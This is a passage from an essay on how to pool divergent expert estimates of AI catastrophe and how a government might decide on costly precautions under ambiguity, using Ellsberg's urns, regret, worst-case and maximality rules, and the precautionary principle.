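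If the two people state only their probability of heads on the next toss, roughly 70% and 30%, the arithmetic mean is also about right. This works because each prediction reflects the same number of tosses. An estimate of AI catastrophe is also a single prediction, but the AI panel's estimates don't reflect equal amounts of evidence.

### What each rule keeps and loses

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each outcome should be one third, and the arithmetic mean gives that. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, which adds up to about 97%, and the median gives each 25%, which adds up to 75%. A government that used either of the last two methods separately for extinction, permanent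 disempowerment and neither could end up with probabilities that don't add up to 100%.

Geometric pooling can avoid this by rescaling the results to add up to 100%. But the pooled probability of the first outcome is then 32.5% if the experts are asked only whether it will happen, and 33.3% if they are also asked about the other two outcomes, even though each expert's estimate for the first is the same in both cases.

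When new evidence arrives, the arithmetic mean depends on whether we update before or after averaging. Suppose all five panellists learn something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The result is 34% if they update before we average their probabilities, but 57% if we average first and then update the mean. The geometric mean of odds gives 5.7% in either order, a property that statisticians call *external Bayesianity*. Dietrich and List value it because without it, someone could influence the group's opinion by choosing when to release information.

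Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that a good rule needs this property. They imagine two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. One thinks it very likely and the other very unlikely. When the newspaper reports that the horse won, the person who expected it deserves more weight in predicting today's race. If our panellists' weights change in proportion to how strongly each expected the news, the most alarmed member's weight rises from 20% to 44%, and the arithmetic mean is 57% in either order. So the conflict comes from keeping the weights fixed, which makes little sense if the aim is to find out who is right.

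| Property | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplying separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of rival outcomes add up to 100% | Yes | No | After rescaling | After rescaling |
| When everyone agrees, the result is what they all say | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The result for a claim depends only on opinions about that claim | Yes | Yes | Not after rescaling | Not after rescaling |
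| Shared news has the same effect before or after pooling | Only if the weights change | For yes-or-no questions with an odd number of people | Yes | No, it counts once per person |

With more than two possible outcomes, no rule with fixed weights can have all four properties unless it gives one person all the weight. Weighted arithmetic means are the only rules that always have the first three, but they lack the fourth. All these rules can also create a link between events that every panellist considers unrelated. Dietrich and List don't think this is always a fault, since the panellists' agreement may be accidental.

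### "Dissolving" AI risk

The choice of average greatly affects the result in Bates (2022), *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay's best estimate of the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, assuming somebody has built AI with general abilities like a person's. Bates, a health economist, surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. Their direct estimates of this probability averaged 23.2%. They also gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Joe Carlsmith's report, and multiplying the average for each step gave 18.7%.

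Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts by taking the answer to each step from a randomly chosen respondent. The risk was below 3% in about half of these forecasts and 50% or more in about one in twenty. The geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%.

Many forecasts are low because a high estimate for one step can't make up for a low estimate for another when the probabilities are multiplied. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. If one step falls to 10% and another rises to 100%, the product is 1.3%. Bates concludes that averages mislead when uncertainty about the steps spans orders of magnitude, and that the risk is probably low.

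Bates borrowed the technique from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to explain why we see no alien civilisations. The average is misleading in their problem because it is an average number of civilisations, and the question was how likely it is that there are any. If a coin toss had decided whether the universe would contain ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be an even chance that we were alone. Bates's 5,000 results are already probabilities of catastrophe, so someone who thinks that one of them is right, and that each is equally likely to be, should take their arithmetic mean, which is about 9.6%.

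For a single choice valued by its expected outcome, the arithmetic mean is the only feature of the spread that counts. If a catastrophe would do harm *H*, and you give weight *w*ᵢ to an estimate *p*ᵢ, the expected harm is

*H*(*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ).

The sum in brackets is the weighted arithmetic mean. Two sets of estimates with the same mean give the same expected harm, however much their medians differ.

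Mixing answers from different people also lowers the result. Suppose Ann gives 10% to each of six steps and Ben gives 95% to each. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 74%, with a mean of 37%. If we pick each step's answer from Ann or Ben at random, the average product is only 2.1%, because few mixed forecasts take all six answers from Ben. When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. The estimate for the same 42 people can therefore be 1.6% or 23%, depending mostly on the method.

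Bates asks readers not to put too much emphasis on the 1.6% and cares more about the spread, which can matter to a decision. A precaution that halved the risk whichever panel member was right would cut our panel's arithmetic mean by 12.3 percentage points. If it was too mild for the world the most alarmed member describes and worked only where the risk was 25% or less, it would cut the mean by only 2.8 points. Someone choosing between precautions needs to know in which possible worlds each one would work, and the mean doesn't contain that information.

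### Should disagreement change your mind?

A panellist who learns what the other four think has to decide whether to change her own estimate. Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill that five friends are splitting equally. You calculate in your head that each share is $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen argues that you should now be equally confident in the two answers. Any judgement of who made the mistake has to be independent of the reasoning in dispute, so you can't dismiss your friend's answer just because it differs from yours. Adam Elga defends a similar position, the *equal weight view*, on which the disagreement itself is no reason to think that you are the better judge if you thought beforehand that you and your friend were equally likely to be right.

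By contrast, Thomas Kelly at first argued that if two people have the same evidence and only one has reasoned well from it, their opinions cancel out and leave the original evidence, so the one who reasoned well should keep their opinion. He later accepted that other people's opinions can outweigh that evidence, and argued that the right response depends on everything you know, including how strong the original evidence is. Elkin and Pettigrew connect his later view with rules that can weight opinions differently from case to case.

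Kelly's objection is convincing when the evidence clearly favours one side. If a friend insists that everyone's share of a $200 bill is $450, you should trust your own sum. The evidence on AI catastrophe doesn't point clearly to any one figure, and no simple calculation can check an estimate. A panellist therefore has less reason to hold to her own figure than you do in the bill example, and disagreement from well-informed people should make her less sure of any extreme estimate.

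Giving two estimates equal weight doesn't settle the combined probability, because the result depends on how they are averaged. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration ended with estimates of 20% and 0.12%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. Philosophers also dispute whether the same evidence can justify more than one probability. If it can, both camps may be reasonable, and a figure between their estimates is a compromise that doesn't correct an error.

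### Copies and disputed experts

If nine students of the most alarmed panellist join the panel and repeat their teacher's 95%, the arithmetic mean rises from 24.7% to 70%, the geometric mean of odds from 1.5% to 60%, and the median from 3% to 95%. The students would have said 95% whether or not their teacher was right, so their answers add no evidence about AI, and the fourteen people should count as five.

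The students would deserve some weight of their own if they had checked the arguments and might have come to a different conclusion. Real experts' opinions are usually partly independent. They read the same papers and talk to one another, but some also work inside AI companies and see things that others don't. Treating a whole field as one voice therefore ignores some independent thought. Counting every name still overstates how much there is, as it did with the 241 language models that agreed on about 10%.

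The equal weight view applies only to people who are equally good judges, whom philosophers call *epistemic peers*. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 while the two of you are counting how many people will attend a conference. You would be right to conclude that something is wrong with him and to keep trusting your arithmetic. The same reasoning is dangerous in the AI debate, because the panellists at one in a million and 95% could each take the other's answer as proof that the other has lost touch with reality, and neither would ever have to learn from the other. Christensen's demand for independent grounds is meant to prevent this.

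Independent grounds are hard to find when people disagree about who the experts are. Suppose our two lowest panellists are professional forecasters, the two highest are specialists in AI safety, and the one at 3% builds AI systems. A minister who thinks that only people with technical knowledge of AI count as experts would leave out the forecasters and get an arithmetic mean of 41%. A minister who thinks that safety specialists chose their field because they were already worried would leave out the safety specialists and get 1.1%. Both ministers use the same formula and could defend their choice of experts, and forecasting records can't show which of them is right.

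### What a pooled number is good for

Dietrich and List distinguish pooling estimates to find the truth from pooling them to represent a group fairly. They think only the second aim can justify the arithmetic mean. That seems too strong, because the mean is also the most reasonable thing to believe when exactly one panellist is right and you have no idea who. A committee that has to act together can adopt the mean even if none of its members believes the result. In the 2023 collaboration, 10% would have been a fair compromise between the two camps, although both thought it was wrong.

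A pooled number can also show whether opinion is changing, if the same people answer the same question and the pooling rule stays the same. Otherwise, the number may move even though nobody has changed their mind. For example, our panel's median falls from 3% to 1.7% when one member leaves.

An outsider who needs a single probability to compare expected outcomes should use the arithmetic mean, weighting each expert by how likely she thinks that expert is to be right. For our panel, the 24.7% would then be her own credence. She couldn't defend it as the experts' view, because four of the five believe something very different.

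The 24.7% also doesn't show how far apart the panellists are or why. If all five had said 24.7%, the mean would be the same, but learning which of them was the best judge wouldn't change the estimate. In our panel, learning this could move the estimate to one in a million or to 95%. Anyone who cites the mean should therefore also report the five answers, the reasons for them, and any signs that the panellists had copied one another.

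## What is the prudent choice when the probability itself is in dispute?

A minister who has heard the five panellists could pool their answers into one number and act on it, but that number would not show how little anyone knows about the odds. Many people think that not knowing the odds is itself a reason for caution. Daniel Ellsberg explored this attitude with urns of coloured balls in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

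### Ellsberg's urns

Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Drawing a red ball wins $100. Many people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix, and they still prefer it when black wins instead. If they avoided the other urn because they thought it held fewer red balls, they would switch to it when black wins, since it would hold more black balls.

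Econport, an online library of economics experiments, describes a version with a single urn. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on "red" than on "black", but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black can justify both choices. Anyone who prefers "red" to "black" must think black is less likely than red. Yellow wins both of the other bets, so anyone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think black is more likely than red.

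The statistician Leonard Savage had proposed axioms under which a rational person always acts as if they assigned a single probability to each event. Ellsberg's subjects violated these axioms, but he found their behaviour deliberate and orderly. He suggested that people in this position act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. Someone whose best guess is 30 black balls might value the bet on black as if there were only 25. Economists now call this attitude ambiguity aversion, where *ambiguity* means having to choose without an agreed or well-founded probability.

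Ellsberg's urns show that people dislike ambiguity, but not that they are right to. The economist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a player can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black. The chance of winning from the unknown urn is then exactly 50%, whatever it contains. This works because the player may bet on either colour. Nobody can choose to benefit from an AI catastrophe instead of being harmed by it, so Raiffa's method doesn't help the minister.

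### The break-even probability

Suppose an AI catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and a precaution would halve its probability, whatever that probability is. If the probability is *p*, the expected harm is 100*p* without the precaution and 50*p* with it. The precaution is therefore worth paying for if it costs less than 50*p*. If it costs 1, it is worth its cost whenever *p* is above 2%, which is its *break-even probability*. In general,

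break-even probability = cost ÷ (harm × share of the risk removed).

If the precaution removed only a tenth of the risk for the same cost, its break-even probability would be 10%. If instead the catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm rather than 100, the break-even probability would be 0.02%. So two people who agree on the probability can still disagree about the precaution if one thinks the catastrophe would be far worse.

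The usual rule is to maximise *expected value*, which here means choosing the option with the lower expected total loss (the harm of a catastrophe plus the price of the precaution). Under this rule, the minister only needs to know whether the probability is above 2%. Pooling the panel's answers gives about 25%, 3% or 1.5%, depending on the formula.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected cost of going ahead | Expected cost with the precaution |
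|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 13.5 |
| 3% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1.5% | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The precaution is worth taking on expected value if the probability is 25% or 3%, but not if it is 1.5%. A minister who has no good reason to choose one pooling formula over another therefore can't use expected value to decide, even when the precaution is cheap.

Instead of a single number, she could use a *probability range*, a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose hers runs from 0.01% to 90%, slightly narrower than the spread of the panel's answers.

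### Choosing with a range

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe two steps for making a decision without a single probability. The first is to discard every *dominated* option. An option is dominated if some other option never does worse and sometimes does better. If a rival precaution also halved the risk but cost 2, it would be dominated by the one that costs 1. Almost everyone accepts this step. The second step is to choose among the remaining options, and Dominitz and Manski think that some methods for doing this are reasonable but none is best. The first step leaves the minister with both of her options, because going ahead is better if the probability is below 2% and the precaution is better if it is above.

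*Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati 2024) surveys the theories that grew out of Ellsberg's paper. In one of the best known, proposed in 1989 by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person judges each option by its expected value at the probability in the range that makes it look worst. This *worst-case choice* accounts for the bets on the single urn. At worst, "red" has a one-in-three chance of winning and "black" has none, while "black or yellow" has a two-in-three chance and "red or yellow" only one in three. For the minister, the worst probability is 90% whatever she does. At that probability, going ahead has an expected cost of 90 and taking the precaution has an expected cost of 46, so she should take the precaution.

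Savage suggested a less pessimistic rule in 1951. The *regret* of an option at a given probability is how much worse it does than the best option at that probability. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret over the whole range is smallest. Going ahead causes the most regret at 90%, where it costs 90 and the precaution costs 46, a difference of 44. The precaution causes the most regret at 0.01%, where the minister pays 1 and gets almost nothing for it, a regret of about 1. She should therefore take the precaution under this rule too.

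A third rule, *maximality*, forbids an option only if some other option beats it at every probability in the range, so it rules out little more than dominated options. Because the range includes probabilities above and below 2%, the rule permits the minister to make either choice.

### When the precaution is expensive

If the precaution costs 30 instead of 1, its break-even probability is 60%, and the rules no longer agree.

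| | Going ahead | Precaution costing 30 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at 25% | 25 | 42.5 | Going ahead |
| Expected cost at the worst probability (90%) | 90 | 75 | Precaution |
| Largest regret | 15 | 30 | Going ahead |

Each rule sets a limit on what the minister should pay to halve the risk. Under expected value, the limit is 50*p*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe. Worst-case choice amounts to using the top of the range, so its limit is 50 × 90%, or 45. For the regret rule, let *c* be the cost of the precaution. The largest regret from going ahead without it is 45 − *c*, and the largest from taking it is about *c*. These are equal when *c* is 22.5, which is the rule's limit. With only these two options, minimising the largest regret is the same as using the midpoint of the range, about 45%.

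| Rule | Most it would have the minister pay |
|---|---|
| Expected value at 1.5% | 0.75 |
| Expected value at 3% | 1.5 |
| Expected value at 25% | 12.5 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 22.5 |
| Worst-case choice | 45 |
| Maximality | Either choice permitted between 0.005 and 45 |

If a precaution costs less than 0.75, the dispute hardly matters, because maximality at least permits it and every other rule in the table supports it. If it costs more than 45, every rule rejects it. Between those limits, the minister's decision depends on which rule she uses. For a measure as costly as a long halt to AI development, she may have to defend her choice of rule as well as the range of probabilities.

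### Does a rational person need an exact probability?

Some philosophers reject probability ranges altogether. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person has an exact probability for every claim. Suppose your range for rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. Elga tells you that he will offer you two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
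- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. But Bet A is worth $12.50 on average if the chance of rain is 10%, and −$5 if it is 80%, so maximality permits you to refuse it, and Bet B for the same kind of reason. You could therefore refuse both and end up with nothing, even though you knew that taking both would earn you $5. Nobody with an exact probability would refuse both, because Bet A is worth taking at any probability below 60% and Bet B at any above 40%.

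A government could make the same mistake with a precaution. Suppose the precaution that costs 1 comes in two instalments of 0.5 and works only if the government pays both. Maximality permits the government to pay the first. The second then has a break-even probability of 1%, which is well inside the range, so maximality also permits the government to stop. If it stops, it has spent 0.5 and gained no protection, which is worse at every probability than never starting.

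One reply is to apply the rules to whole plans instead of single steps. The plan to refuse both bets is dominated, because taking both leaves you better off whatever the weather. Elga objects that by the time he offers Bet B, its consequences are the same whether or not you refused Bet A, so if you care only about money, your earlier choice gives you no reason to treat Bet B differently. That objection may be a good one for a gambler who decides afresh each time, but a government can avoid the problem by committing the money for the whole precaution at once.

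*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) gives a separate answer for worst-case choice, taken from Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Someone who uses the rule and thinks ahead will realise that if she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, because Bet B on its own could lose $7.50 on average. If she takes Bet A, she will also take Bet B, because the two together guarantee her $5. She therefore takes both.

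Elga's second argument is against rules that turn a range of probabilities into an exact price. If your range for rain is 10% to 80% and you always use the midpoint, you should pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Elga argues that evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45% is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45. The same objection applies to the limits of 22.5 and 45 for the minister's precaution. But a budget has to contain a number. The minister can adopt a rule that produces one based on how cautious she has decided to be, without believing that the number describes the world.

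Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga's case falls short. Even if Elga is right, his conclusion doesn't help the minister much. He says she must have an exact probability, but not which one, and he allows that several could be reasonable on the same evidence, so she would still have to choose between 25%, 3% and 1.5%.

### Where the range ends

Worst-case choice depends only on the highest probability in the range, so one alarmed panellist could determine the minister's decision. If the range ends at 90%, she should pay up to 45. If she ends it at 50%, her limit falls to 25 and she should reject the precaution that costs 30. If she ends it at 20%, her limit is 10.

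Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that this gives extreme probabilities too much influence. They compare a range of probabilities to a committee whose members each hold one of them. A policy that most members rate highly can lose to one that the most pessimistic member considers slightly better.

Defenders can reply that a probability doesn't belong in the range just because somebody has stated it. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin would rate how reliable each probability is and ignore those that score too low before looking for the worst case among the rest. Dominitz and Manski warn against making the range so narrow that it implies knowledge nobody has, or so wide that it ignores what people do know. They recommend starting with very weak assumptions and strengthening them step by step, to see how much each assumption narrows the range and whether the assumption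 is believable.

The break-even probability makes that exercise easier. For the precaution that costs 30, the minister has to decide whether she can rule out every probability above 60%, which is hard, and reasonable people will disagree. For the one that costs 1, she has to rule out every probability above 2% to justify going without it, which would mean dismissing the panellists who estimated 3%, 25% and 95%. Worst-case choice is therefore much less arbitrary for cheap precautions than for expensive ones.

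The rule also gives strange results when people apply it to outcomes instead of probabilities. If the minister goes ahead, the worst outcome is a catastrophe, with a loss of 100. If she takes a precaution that adds a loss of 1, the worst outcome is that the catastrophe happens anyway, with a total loss of 101. On that reasoning, she should reject every precaution that leaves any chance of catastrophe. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version avoids this by comparing expected values.

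Even their version can make people pay to avoid information. Suppose you hold a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, so it is worth $50. A friend tosses the coin out of your sight and draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn with the unknown mix of red and black. She offers to tell you whether the results match, where heads matches red and tails matches black. If they match, you win only if the ball is red, so your chance of winning is now the unknown share of red balls. If they don't match, it is the unknown share of black balls. Either share could be zero, so under the worst-case rule your ticket becomes worthless whatever she says, and you should pay her up to $50 not to tell you. Mogensen counts this among the rule's significant drawbacks, and notes that maximality sometimes permits people to avoid free information but does not require them to.

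### Regret and the options nobody chooses

The regret rule is less sensitive to the top of the range, but it depends on which options are available, because regret is the gap between an option and the best one available. When the precaution costs 30, its largest regret is 30 and the largest regret of going ahead is 15, so the minister should go ahead. If an adviser then mentions a third option, a ban that costs 50 and removes the risk completely, the ban becomes the best option at 90%, and the regret of the other two is measured against it.

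| | Expected cost at 0.01% | Expected cost at 90% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 0.01 | 90 | 40 |
| Precaution costing 30 | 30 | 75 | 30 |
| Ban costing 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The minister should reject the ban, whose largest regret is 50. But adding the ban to the options means she should now take the precaution instead of going ahead, although nothing about either has changed. The precaution is also no longer the best option at any probability, because going ahead is better than the precaution below 60% and the ban is better than it above 40%.

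Mogensen and Thorstad compare this with an election in which a losing candidate's presence changes who wins. They consider it a serious fault because people can divide policies into options in many ways. An official who wanted the precaution could get it by adding a ban to the list of options.

Dominitz and Manski find the regret rule appealing because it limits how far a decision can fall short of the best one. On this view, the ban is relevant even if nobody chooses it, because it shows how much the minister could lose by going ahead. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, defend using regret on the grounds that decision-makers don't want to look foolish later compared with the alternatives they turned down. Politicians have reason to worry about that, but it is a poor reason to let an official's list of options determine what happens to everyone else.

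Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied the regret rule to climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 models from published assumptions about population, economic growth, warming, damage and the cost of cutting emissions. They worked out the best emissions policy for each model, then tested each policy in all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret brought net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. The policy that maximised expected welfare, with the models treated as equally likely, took nearly thirty years longer. Under the policy with the smallest maximum regret, peak warming averaged 2.2°C and never exceeded 2.6°C. Across all the policies and models, peak warming averaged 2.6°C and reached as much as 5°C.

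The regret rule led to faster cuts because emitting too much carbon caused much more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets came from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth, an assumption that economists dispute.

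The same rule would not always support strong action on AI. With the cheap precaution, the possible regret from doing too little is 44 times the possible regret from doing too much. If the precaution costs 30 and a ban is not among the options, the possible regret from doing too much is twice the possible regret from doing too little. Applying the climate result to AI therefore requires an estimate of what the particular precaution would cost.

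### How much does maximality permit?

Maximality has the opposite problem to worst-case choice because it settles very few decisions. It permits the minister to choose either option at any cost from 0.005 to 45, a 9,000-fold range.

Mogensen illustrates the problem by comparing two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a seriously ill child's wish. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500 by handing out bed nets. Saving a life seems obviously better than granting a wish, but saving lives also affects population, economic growth and the environment, each of which could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction.

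The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that, counting future generations, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If he is right, tiny and unpredictable effects on extinction risk matter far more than the child's life. Mogensen thinks the evidence about those effects is so thin that a reasonable range of probabilities would include some at which the money does more good at Make-A-Wish. Maximality then permits donors to choose either charity.

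This argument may also apply to work to reduce the risk of extinction, including the risk from AI. Mogensen points out that nobody has good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aim, and nobody is likely to get any soon. He suspects that maximality doesn't require people to support this work either.

Mogensen does not reject maximality, though one could on these grounds. He is inclined to believe the bed nets are the better choice, but says he can't find a decision theory that supports this without understating our uncertainty. In his view, maximality's great merit is that it doesn't require a preference where the evidence supports none. The rule's defenders can add that people may choose between permitted options for reasons that don't depend on a probability. A minister might take the precaution because the public never agreed to the risk, or go ahead because she thinks the state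 should not restrict people without strong evidence. She should then give that as her reason, rather than claim that her estimate of the risk required the decision.

Some philosophers prefer a slightly stricter rule, which permits an option only if it is the best one at some probability in the range. With two options, this rule and maximality always agree. When the ban is added as a third option, the stricter rule forbids the precaution that costs 30, because it is never the best option. Maximality still permits it, because neither of the other options beats it at every probability. Mogensen notes that the stricter rule also rules out the usual choices in Ellsberg's single-urn bets, since no single probability supports both of them. Anyone who thinks those choices are reasonable has some reason to prefer maximality.

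### Looking for a good enough result

Engineers and policy analysts often use a different approach called *robust satisficing*. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose first asking what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

Suppose the minister will accept any expected cost up to 20. Going ahead meets that limit if the probability of catastrophe is 20% or less. The precaution that costs 1 meets it up to 38%, so she should take it. The precaution that costs 30 exceeds the limit at every probability, so she should reject it. If her limit is 70 instead, going ahead meets it up to 70% and the precaution that costs 30 meets it up to 80%, so the precaution is the better choice. With these options, robust satisficing favors a precaution whenever the limit is more than twice the precaution's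 cost, unless the limit is so high that both options meet it across the whole range of probabilities. The minister therefore has to justify her limit, just as someone who uses worst-case choice has to justify the top of the range.

Mogensen and Thorstad use another comparison to voting to explain why someone should look for a good enough result instead of the option that is best at the largest number of probabilities. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone, so the mixture wins. If the ballot lists two versions of the mixture and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% and taxes alone win. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, most supporters of the mixture would vote for both versions and one of them would win. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, with each probability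 in the range as a voter.

This advantage lasts only if the standard for "good enough" doesn't depend on the other options. The RAND researchers usually define it as having a small regret, which brings back the problem of the unchosen ban. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed limit, particularly for catastrophes. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, they write, we would call it a catastrophe even if we learned that nobody could have prevented it. Regret would be zero because no available choice would have been better, but the outcome would be just as bad.

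A harder problem is deciding which of two sets of probabilities is wider. In the minister's case it is easy, because the cheap precaution is acceptable at every probability at which going ahead is. Often, though, the two policies do well in different parts of the range. Someone then has to measure those parts, and the measurement can look much like a probability. If the minister spreads her weight evenly over the range from 0.01% to 90%, the average is 45%. If she spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the step from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%, the average is about 10%. Either way, she seems to end up with the single number she was trying to avoid.

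Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that weighing the parts of a range need not mean assigning probabilities to them. A weight is a probability only if exactly one member of the range is correct and the decision maker doesn't know which. If the whole range is the right response to weak evidence, no single member is correct, so the weights aren't probabilities. They aren't sure that this will persuade people, partly because supporters of robust satisficing often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one.

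### When the precaution could backfire

In every example so far, the precaution is certain to halve the risk, but a real precaution might increase it. Grossi argued that bans can stall research on how to control AI, and strict rules in one country might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Suppose the precaution that costs 1 could have any effect from halving the probability of catastrophe to raising it by a tenth, and nobody can say how likely each effect is.

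| | Going ahead | Precaution that could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost in the worst case | 90 | 100 |
| Largest regret | 44 | 10 |

In the worst case, the minister pays 1 for the precaution and it raises the probability from 90% to 99%. Under the worst-case rule, she would have paid 45 for a precaution that was certain to work, but she should now go ahead without this one. The result would be the same even if the precaution were free and could raise the risk by only a hundredth. People who appeal to the worst case to support restrictions on AI therefore have to show that the restrictions could not raise the risk at all, or use a different rule.

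The regret rule still supports the precaution because the possible benefit is much larger than the possible harm. It would not if the two were equally large. Suppose the range stops at 60%, and the precaution could cut that to 30% or raise it to 90%. The largest regret is then 29 from going ahead and 31 from taking the precaution, so she should go ahead.

Maximality permits either choice. It would do so even if everyone agreed that the probability of catastrophe was exactly 25%, because the precaution could then lower the minister's expected cost from 25 to 13.5 or raise it to 28.5.

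Ambiguity is therefore a reason both for and against the precaution. A supporter who says that a catastrophe can't be ruled out must also admit that the precaution might make one more likely.

If the minister is willing to estimate the probability that the precaution will backfire, she can calculate a break-even value for that too. Suppose the precaution will either halve the risk of catastrophe or raise it by a tenth. If she puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, the precaution is worth its cost of 1 as long as she thinks the chance of it backfiring is below 77%. If she puts it at 3%, that chance has to be below 28%. The smaller she thinks the danger is, the more confident she needs to be that the precaution will work.

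## Should costly precautions wait until the estimates are better founded?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a government that can't tell whether a costly precaution is worthwhile must wait for a better estimate. In their view, it has no right to restrict people based on the estimates it has now.

### The argument from legitimacy

The argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes like this:

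- A government may limit people's freedom only for reasons it can explain to them, and never because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".
- Nobody can give such reasons for any particular probability of AI catastrophe.
- A government therefore can't justify restrictions on AI by citing those probabilities.

The first premise is political. A government that takes something away from people because of a forecast owes them the reasons behind it, since they can't ignore the forecast as they could a racing tip. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters most when a measure is very burdensome and the burden falls much more heavily on some people than on others. For example, restricting open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt, would take them away from people who would benefit from them, because of a danger that may not exist. They ask for less justification when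 the stakes are lower, as in preparing for economic disruption, and they don't mind if companies use forecasts in their own decisions.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion rules out only one kind of reason for restricting AI. A government could still act because something has already gone wrong, or because the public never agreed to the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development altogether, so they need to show that these other reasons fail too.

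Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as a reason. The AI estimates have some basis, though a thin one. If only a measured rate or a reliable theory counts, the premise is true, but the same standard would undermine rules that most people accept. For example, regulators keep a new aircraft on the ground until its maker has made a detailed case that it is safe, even though nobody can confirm by testing that its systems will fail less than once in a billion hours.

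The biggest difficulty with waiting for better estimates is that if nobody can show that the risk is 10%, nobody can show that it is negligible either, so reasonable people can also reject the belief that AI is safe enough to build. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar complaint by Simon Caney about climate change, that the people who take the risk get nearly all of the benefits while others bear most of the danger. By the same reasoning, AI companies owe the public an explanation for going ahead.

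Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their premise concerns force by the state, and that people are normally free to do what nobody has shown to be harmful. That is a reasonable starting point, but most people who hold it also accept the *harm principle*, which says that a government may restrict someone's liberty to prevent harm to others. It usually requires that the harm be severe and probable, that the victims did not accept it voluntarily, and that the restriction be proportionate. Death in an AI catastrophe would be severe and involuntary, so the dispute is over whether a harm has to be probable before the state may act.

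### The precautionary principle

Many philosophers and environmental lawyers would relax that condition, a position they call the *precautionary principle*. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

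About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They said that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They put the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity. They also said the decision must be open and democratic, include the people it might affect, and consider every alternative, including no action.

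The Rio version of the precautionary principle only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay. A government could accept it and still refuse to halt AI development on the grounds that a halt isn't cost-effective. The Wingspread version would require some precaution against AI but leaves open how much.

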